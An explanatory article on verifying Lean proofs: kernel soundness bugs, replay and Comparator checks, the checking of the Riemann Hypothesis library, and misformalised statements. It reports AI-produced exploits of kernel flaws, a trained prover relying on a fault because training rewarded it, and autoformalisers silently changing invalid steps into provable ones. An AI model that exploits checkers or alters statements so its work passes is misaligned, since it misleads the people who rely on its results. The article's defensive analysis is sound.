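Two of the flaws concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates an induction rule from each definition. If the kernel accepts a malformed definition, the resulting rule can make false statements provable.

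A false result about the Collatz conjecture exposed the July flaw that affected Comparator. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance and that contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. This timeline comes from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which a user named skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes.

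The false disproof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but an unrelated flaw made the old version wrongly accept it. Someone else had reported the nanoda flaw, and its developers had fixed it, a week before the report on Lean's own kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs at about that time.

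Selsam found the August flaws by deliberately searching for them, and an OpenAI agent built two different exploits from one of them. Trail of Bits, a security company, found another fault that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents an invalid proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepts, far shorter than the 13 million lines of Anthropic's real formalisation. Because the theorem is true, a reader who considers only whether the conclusion is plausible would not notice the problem, but the same method would have worked just as well for a false statement.

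So far, people have gone looking for these faults. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) treats the bugs as real but the worry about cheating agents as theoretical. His observation about agents is reassuring, but it covers only the ones he has seen and what they try to do. The DeepSeek case suggests a less dramatic risk, that a trained model can come to rely on a fault without anything like a plan to deceive, because training rewarded the outcome.

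### How to recheck an untrusted proof

Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can contain programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean compiles it. A hostile file could therefore attack the checking process, and according to the notes to Lean 4.32.1, such programs already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. The first defence, called a replay, separates the proof from the code that produced it. A tool exports the finished proof objects as plain data, and a new process checks that data without running the original file.

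Lean 4.35 made the procedure a single command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the option `--paranoid` runs four additional kernels. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops with an error if its memory becomes corrupted, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. This version is meant to catch faults like the August memory flaw.

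Replay checks whether the proof objects are valid, but an untrusted file can still prove something other than what the reader expects, or use an axiom the reader would not allow. Comparator checks for both. The person who wants the theorem writes a short "challenge" file containing the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the prover supplies a "solution". Comparator confirms that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms, then passes the proof to one or more kernels. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant recommended challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, because they give both sides a clear target. The reader then has to examine only a short file that the prover did not write.

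Comparator relies on kernels for the last step, so a kernel flaw can defeat it, as the July fault in type definitions did. The fault in 4.32.1 needed a program running in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

The remaining defence is to prove that the checker is sound. Breitner turned to this problem at the end of July. He first tried a "verifying" checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic as it ran, so that every proof it accepted would also have a more basic proof. After some weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and he gave it up. A "verified" checker doesn't need this bookkeeping, because its developers prove once that it accepts no false proof.

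The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. By de Moura's account, "consistent" means that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Every type can be interpreted as a set and every proof as a member of the right set, and no set can serve as a proof of `False`. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, which made up most of the faults of 2026. It does not slow the checker, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

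The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bad enough bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false consistency proof through. The proof also covers only the algorithm, not the compiled program that the computer runs, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still produce a wrong answer. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with a verification tool called Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug.

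Lean's developers also hardened the official kernel. It now rechecks the induction rules that it generates from type definitions, and it no longer builds extremely large numbers, which a short malicious proof could use to exhaust a computer's memory. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, its arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept a false calculation.

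### When a second checker helps

Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for using several kernels: a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a "proof" of a false statement, and both accept every valid proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a false statement's "proof" is one in a million. With p = 0.01 and g = 0.01, the formula then gives a probability of about 0.99 that a statement accepted by both checkers is true, compared with about 0.09 for one checker.

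That calculation assumes that the two checkers' errors are independent. In general, the chance that both falsely accept an object is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second also accepts an object that fooled the first. If one in ten of the objects that fool the first checker also fools the second, b falls only to 0.0001, and the probability is about 0.5. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first, b doesn't fall at all.

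The record of 2026 lies between these extremes. lean4lean shared the July flaw because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself, so it may also inherit faults from Lean's runtime. nanoda's developer wrote it separately, in another language, yet it accepted one of the August exploits. Two teams implementing the same description of a logic can make the same mistake at the same difficult point.

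The Collatz case shows that checkers can fail together even when their flaws are unrelated. A prover that needs both to accept can search for an object that triggers both flaws at once. The chance of a joint failure is then the chance that such an object exists and the search finds it, which can be much higher than the product of the two separate error rates. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels.

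Running the same kernel on ten computers protects against a hardware error or a tampered copy, but not against a bug in the kernel. A checker written in another language protects against runtime faults, and one with a soundness proof protects against mistakes in the algorithm. A new checker is worth adding if it could fail in a different way from those already in use. Breitner and his colleagues have encouraged people to write more checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that collects Lean checkers, had 36 by early December.

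All these checkers still share Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, even a perfect kernel would accept a proof of `False`. Work by Benjamin Werner and by Carneiro had shown that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a closer link: Lean can prove a formula about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if that extended set theory can. Trusting Lean's logic on such questions therefore means trusting a theory that set theorists have studied for decades and that no AI company helped choose.

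### The Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of these defences came in November 2026. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof.

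On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. According to Mint, the discovery came late on 15 November. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude. Earlier in the year Anthropic had reported a lesser result about the zeta function, which Claude found after being asked to work on the hypothesis. A Lean version of that result passed Comparator.

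The proof, a Lean library of about 17 million lines, also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. A search for anything that Lean accepts could have produced such a library by exploiting a bug. Its length is no protection, because a single invalid step could be anywhere in it, and nobody could rule that out by reading. It helped that Alpöge published everything and that the library depended directly only on Mathlib.

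Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began a public log of checks the same day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. The official kernel then replayed every module and rejected none. Compiling alone would not have been enough. The library used Lean 4.33.1, which had the August kernel fixes but still had the fault that Trail of Bits found.

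He also exported the proof as more than 61 gigabytes of plain data. nanoda accepted the whole export in under 28 minutes on 80 threads. con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes on 64 threads, after checking nearly 1.5 million declarations. lean4lean accepted every compiled module, although five exceeded its default limit on computing steps and passed only when rerun with a higher limit.

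At first, two checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined the export because they did not support one kind of type definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche handled that definition. A checker should stop when it reaches something it does not support, because otherwise it would let that part through unchecked.

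To confirm which theorem the library proves, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. con-leche has a mode, developed independently of Comparator, that compares such a file with a solution. On Sutherland's machine, this mode matched all five main theorems to their intended statements, and Comparator's comparison also passed.

The next day, 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof. They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the announcement in *…and the proof is checked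 in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena:

- The statement is the right one. It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts had examined and which the prover did not write.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same export file.
- The library proves that statement and not a similar one. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode agreed on this.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different languages accepted the export, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

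The statement lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had processed the export. Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the export was slower because that kernel uses a single thread. That run and the complete Comparator run were still going on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the technology site iXBT. The two accounts are compatible because other people were running the same checks. The official kernel had already accepted the proof module by module on the first day.

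Claude found the proof, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and, through the programming tool Claude Code, helped Sutherland run his checks. Two checkers written by other people, Bailey's nanoda and the official kernel from Lean's developers, accepted the proof. Without them, an outsider could reasonably have objected that one company's model had been involved at every stage. Sutherland published the exported data with digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, so that others could repeat the checks with their own tools. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT gave a byte-for-byte identical result.

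Lean's logic is an unlikely source of error here too. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a single number could disprove. As with Goldbach's conjecture, the conclusion therefore requires only that Lean's logic is consistent.

The proof could be wrong only if an invalid object got past several kernels after people and AI systems had searched them hard for bugs over the summer. Some of the kernels share ancestry, but nanoda and the official kernel do not share code, and con-leche has a soundness proof. The Collatz case shows that two checkers can accept the same invalid object, though one of them was an outdated version. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". No one can calculate the exact probability, because no one knows how often the kernels' remaining flaws overlap.

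In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Hales then spent more than a decade checking the proof by computer, and finished in 2014. The checks on Alpöge's much longer proof took about a day.

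None of this decides whether the prize will be awarded. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must then pass.

These checks also received unusual effort, as dozens of people volunteered computers and time because the theorem was famous. About 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's October catalogue came with Lean code, but Xena noted on 12 November that in many such cases nobody had yet applied the tests systematically. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. For the papers with Lean code, knowing that a file compiled does not tell a reader whether it would pass a replay or what its formal statement says.

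## Whether the theorem proved is the theorem that was meant

The checks on the Riemann Hypothesis library established that a certain formula follows from Lean's axioms. Checking the proof with more kernels cannot settle whether that formula expresses the conjecture Riemann made in 1859, which is a question of statement fidelity.

### A famous conjecture in one line

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many primes p have a partner, p + 2, that is also prime. In other words, for any number n there is a larger p with this property. Someone translating that into Lean might write:

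```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p : Nat, n < p → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

Here `p.Prime` means that p is prime, and ∧ means "and". The statement looks plausible at a glance, but the last line is a complete proof of it. The proof uses 0 as the witness for every n, so it only has to show that if n is less than 0, then 0 and 2 are both prime. No natural number is less than 0, and an "if–then" statement with a false "if" part is true. The kernel accepts the proof, which contains no `sorry`.

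The mistake is the arrow after `n < p`, which means "implies". It turns the requirement that p exceed n into an assumption, and a badly chosen p makes the assumption false. The statement needs "and" in that place:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p : Nat, n < p ∧ (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) := by
  sorry
```

Now the witness must be larger than n, so 0 no longer works, and proving the theorem is as hard as proving the conjecture.

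A reader who suspected the first version could test it by changing `p + 2` to `p + 1`. The theorem should then be false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. But the one-line proof still works, which shows that the formula was never a claim about infinitely many primes.

### How translations go wrong

Contradictory hypotheses have a similar effect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing provers. One statement described N as the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that no smaller number is a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No positive N can meet the assumption, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it applies to nothing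 and has a trivial proof.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Mathlib usually defines functions to return a value for every input, so 2 / 0 is 0, and the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. On paper a − b + b = a always holds, but in Lean it fails for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because 0 + 3 is 3. An AI can "disprove" a conjecture by finding a case that involves division by zero, which mathematicians would not count as a counterexample. A translator who writes "natural number" where the problem is about positive integers also lets in 0.

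A missing hypothesis can make a true theorem false. The extreme value theorem, for example, states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) reaches a largest value somewhere in the set. If the translator leaves out "nonempty", the empty set is a counterexample. Some omissions do no harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version drops the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. They consider the condition essential, but the result holds in any dimension, given the axiom of choice, so the Lean version is a more general true theorem.

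Sometimes the translation is accurate but the original problem is wrong. One problem in ProverBench, another benchmark, gives the solutions of an equation with two variables swapped, so a faithful formal version of it is also false.

For someone relying on certificates, errors that make a statement easier to prove matter most. A formal statement that is false or too hard wastes computation and yields no certificate, but one that is too weak may yield a valid certificate for something nobody asked about.

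### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns in Lean statements, such as a division whose denominator might be zero. They ran these programs on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in total, many of them duplicates. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, but a warning means only that a program could not rule out a fault.

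In 398 cases the programs also produced a machine-checked proof of the fault, such as values that refute the statement. Half of these, 199, are improper axioms in ProverBench, which are little evidence of how often people mistranslate mathematics. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems, or at most one problem in 39. That figure excludes all statements that make sense on their own but do not match the problem as worded, because a pattern search cannot detect them.

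Language models can look for such differences, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems whose errors they had already labelled. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real.

To test how much the faults affect provers' scores, they also hand-corrected 20 problems with proven faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, pass rates fell when people repaired the statements that were too easy.

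In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. None contained `sorry`, and the only extra axioms were ones that trust Lean's compiler. Eleven of Kimina's proofs relied on those axioms through `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of running compiled code. This is a good result by the standards of the previous section, but their alignment score, which compares each formal statement with the problem in words, marked 15.2 per cent of DeepSeek's test items as mismatched.

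That score comes from a language model that converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Yang and colleagues note that their rate of 15.2 per cent is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate expert annotators found in other work. But two methods can produce similar rates while marking different statements, so the figure is a rough estimate. Their audit also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the problem statements with `sorry` where the proofs should be.

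Human review reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, maintained by Google DeepMind. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but the maintainers have still had to fix 291 mistranslations. They also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these changed the meaning but left a problem at least as hard as the intended one, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

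Even if only 3% of the statements a prover tries are faulty, they can make up a much larger share of the ones it proves. Suppose a prover works through 1,000 open conjectures, and mistakes have made 30 of them much easier than intended. If it proves half of those 30 and one in a hundred of the rest, the kernel accepts about 25 proofs, and 15 of them are for the wrong theorem. These success rates are invented, but the faulty share will rise whenever faithful open problems are hard and faulty ones are easy. *Formal Conjectures* uses this effect to find faulty statements. Its maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the collection, and when they inspect its proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find mistranslations.

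### Erdős problems that changed on the way

The best-known example is Aristotle's proof of the easier of two versions of Erdős problem 124. The statement had two separate flaws. The version in DeepMind's collection at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which did no harm because the proof never used it. Separately, Erdős's own papers left out a condition. Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran the system, believed that the formal statement was faithful to the problem on the Erdős website. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao pointing out that nobody had noticed the missing condition until Alexeev applied the tool.

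It is not clear that this is a misformalisation, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it. In the Lean community forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, wrote that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős did ask in at least one source. Erdős may have known the easy argument and miswritten the problem. But the 1996 paper that posed the harder version does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Checking a translation assumes that the original has a definite meaning, and here nobody can say for certain which version Erdős meant.

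The number of problems counted as solved can fall on closer inspection even when no proof is at fault. In a larger test, a DeepMind agent called AlphaProof Nexus tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and proved or disproved nine. *Formal Conjectures* reports this as nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven, because some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, and they consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the agent settled two out of three parts of one and only a variant of another. The third depends on the meaning of "density", which has several technical definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

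Alexeev's work on Erdős problems, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues summarise it, found a missing hypothesis in problem 56. In problem 480, the formal statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Attempts to formalise problem 978 improved the original question, which asks whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. If that power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no, and mathematicians exclude such cases without saying so. The website now lists the exclusion among the problem's hypotheses.

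### Automatic tests of a translation

Programs called autoformalisers increasingly do the translating. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they translate mistakes as faithfully as correct mathematics. The researchers took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and a language model altered each step slightly to make it invalid. Each autoformaliser translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of an invalid step is provable, the autoformaliser must have changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

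In one example, a step concerns a number x with 3^x = 5, and the altered version replaces the correct figure, 45, with 51. The Kimina autoformaliser treated x as a real number in the correct version but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the wrong step became provable.

Four autoformalisers built for the task all showed high rates of silent correction, and Goedel, which did best on correct steps, had the highest rate on the harder problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which teaches the specialised systems to produce provable statements. The altered steps were mostly invalid, as intended. On average, three language models judged 97.8 per cent of them invalid, and human annotators agreed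 with one of those models on 95.9 per cent of a sample. The test still misses many translation errors. For example, a program that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a method that compares the consequences of statements. It treats two statements as meaning the same thing if the same claims follow from both and both follow from the same claims. One program reads the theorem in words and writes "probes", which are smaller claims that should or should not follow from it. Another translates the probes into Lean, and a prover spends up to 30 seconds trying to derive each one from the candidate Lean statement.

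One of their cases is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that it cannot keep getting steeper without limit the way 1/x does near 0. The candidate translation left out "closed". A suitable probe is the claim that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. This claim is false, so it should not follow from a correct translation. It does follow from the faulty one, so the method reports a mismatch.

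On a benchmark made mostly of deliberately altered statements, the method caught 89.6 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful ones. A language model that judged the pairs directly caught 63.3 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. On 384 translations by a language model, the method agreed with expert annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. These results call for some caution because the reporting contains slips. The abstract gives 41.2 per cent as the score for checking only that a statement compiles, but the results table gives 11.4 per cent for that and 41.2 per cent for a different baseline. The benchmark's listed categories also total 2,132 pairs, not the stated 2,183.

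Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that the probes need correct labels and that the prover sometimes fails to find a derivation that exists. They also acknowledge that some differences affect none of the probes, as when a statement about groups becomes one about monoids, a more general kind of structure. They recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should review first.

Mohammad and Sheikh's list omits a more basic problem. They count a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to a correct one, but any two theorems are provably equivalent. Take the extreme value theorem and a garbled version they give, which says that for every point y in the set there is a point x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x). The garbled version is trivial, because x can be y. Yet it implies the real theorem, since one can ignore it and prove the real theorem from scratch. The method distinguishes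 the two only because its prover stops after 30 seconds. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of the false alarms, but a strong enough prover would derive every true probe from any candidate. The method should work better for open conjectures, where nobody can yet prove either side of the equivalence outright.

### Who wrote the statement

A proof that passes the checker establishes the formal statement however the proof was found, but the checker does not test whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. It therefore matters whether people wrote the statement before the search began or the prover wrote it.

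The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had formalised the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a statement of the hypothesis, well before Claude found its proof. Mathlib's definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, is the proposition that every complex number s satisfying three hypotheses has real part 1/2.

The three hypotheses are that s is a zero of the zeta function, that it is not one of the trivial zeros, and that it is not 1. The third is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 on paper, but the Lean function must return one, and that arbitrary value should not affect the statement.

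The remaining risk is in `riemannZeta`, which is defined through a long chain of integrals and auxiliary functions. A reader can skip the chain and only has to understand two facts about the function that Mathlib proves and the kernel has checked. The function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … where the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, the zeta function is the only function with both properties, by a standard theorem of complex analysis.

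A mechanical comparison was then enough to confirm that Claude's library proved this definition and not an altered copy. The zeta-function result in OpenAI's October catalogue had weaker support, because nobody had reviewed its formalisation.

Statements in *Formal Conjectures* have served the same purpose for other announcements. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution of the Hopf problem, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. For its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI used the collection's statement and changed only technical details such as imports and notation, and anyone can compare the two versions. A statement written in advance can still be wrong, as the 291 corrections show, but nobody chose its errors to suit a particular proof.

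Other arrangements fall in between. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures, 50 of which came from *Formal Conjectures*. An autoformaliser translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes a post saying he did this "to guard against AI exploits".

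The source of the formal statement matters even when everyone is honest, because one headline can correspond to several theorems. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, proves that the conjecture is false in its literal form. According to the entry, this result is weaker than a problem on a Lean benchmark with nearly the same name, which asks for a larger, fixed improvement over the conjectured limit. Either theorem would justify the headline "unit-distance conjecture is false", but a prover that could choose its own statement would have an easier task with the literal form.

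A prover trying to deceive could go further and change what familiar symbols mean. Lean lets a file define its own notation and its own version of an operation such as addition, so a line that looks standard may not be. Comparator, the checking tool from the previous section, guards against this by requiring every definition the statement depends on to match a trusted copy. This works only if someone other than the prover has written that copy.

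### A verified program with a bug

For theorems about software, the formal statement is a specification of what the program should do. lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, shows how much a specification can leave out. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1,024 megabytes and then decompressing it returns the original data.

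The theorem constrains the decompressor only on files that the compressor made. Two programs that copied data without changing it would satisfy the theorem. lean-zip therefore also has proofs covering the compression format and its checksums.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to attack the library. The theorems and documentation were removed beforehand so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and be discouraged. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, a remarkable result for software of this kind.

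It found two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file can have a listed size of several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, where a large size request wraps around to a small number and the program writes past the end of its memory. The runtime bug is in the trusted base, so a better specification of lean-zip would not have prevented it. The archive bug, however, is a gap in what people chose to state. Calling the program "verified" hides that gap, because the proofs cover only particular functions.

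### Reading the statement

A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, and its proof takes 17 million. If people can check those few lines themselves, the prover's reliability no longer matters for the rest. This is the best defence of machine-checked proofs against the worry that the theorem proved is not the one that was meant.

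Having people read the formal statement works well when its definitions come from a library that many people use for other purposes, since an error in a widely used definition tends to surface when somebody's proof fails. It also helps if the subject is elementary. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, chose that subject partly to reduce the risk of mistranslation. The readers have to know both Lean and the mathematics, and they should read a file that imports only the trusted library.

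Careful readers can miss errors even in short statements. The faulty twin prime theorem differs from the correct one by a single symbol, and problem 480 had one wrong letter. People had read problem 124 for years without noticing the missing condition. Reading is more reliable when readers also test the statement in Lean. They can try to refute it, prove that some object satisfies all its hypotheses, and derive special cases with known answers. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are small supporting theorems like these, most of which test definitions.

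A formal statement takes longer to check when it rests on many new definitions. In November 2025 Kevin Buzzard noted in the thread on problem 124 that Mathlib could not yet express the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to certain curves, and Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Anyone formalizing such a conjecture must first write the missing definitions, and a reader must check all of them. If the prover writes them to suit its own proof, nobody has used them for anything else, and there may be no known facts to test them against.

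OpenAI's October catalogue alone has more than 300 manuscripts with Lean code, and somebody would have to read the formal statements in each. Volunteers come forward to do this for famous problems, but not for most results.

Reading may not be enough to check a difficult statement, and the committee reviewing the Yang–Mills theorem had to write stronger tests. The kernel could check the proofs of those tests, but physicists had to decide which properties a theory must have to count as Yang–Mills theory.

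## Written proofs that differ from the proof that was checked

Proof correspondence can fail even when the formal statement exactly matches the theorem in words and several kernels have accepted its proof. The paper that people read may give a different proof, which no kernel has checked.

### Two short proofs

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with the school-level theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1.

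They wrote a deliberately wrong proof of this. They gave the roots of p as −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so they factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concluded that it is at least 0 because both factors are. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the wrong product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The last step also fails, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

They gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof that used the correct factorisation. A proof along those lines might read:

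```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line states the factorisation, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves it by multiplying out. The last line uses the fact that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative. `ring` would fail on the false factorisation. Someone who learned only that the Lean version compiled could easily conclude that the original proof was sound.

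Their other example starts from a correct proof. The trace of a square table of numbers, or matrix, is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, and a matrix is symmetric if its rows read the same as its columns. The theorem is that the trace of A² is at least 0 for every symmetric matrix A of real numbers. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. This doesn't change the trace of A², which is now a sum of squares.

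The model's Lean proof never changes coordinates. It writes the trace of A² as the sum of all products of an entry with its mirror image across the diagonal. Because A is symmetric, each product is a square. For the 2-by-2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere, the written proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10 and the Lean proof gives 1² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 10. Both proofs are valid, but the written proof needs suitable coordinates to exist and the change to them to preserve the trace, and the Lean file doesn't confirm either fact.

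### Two estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper

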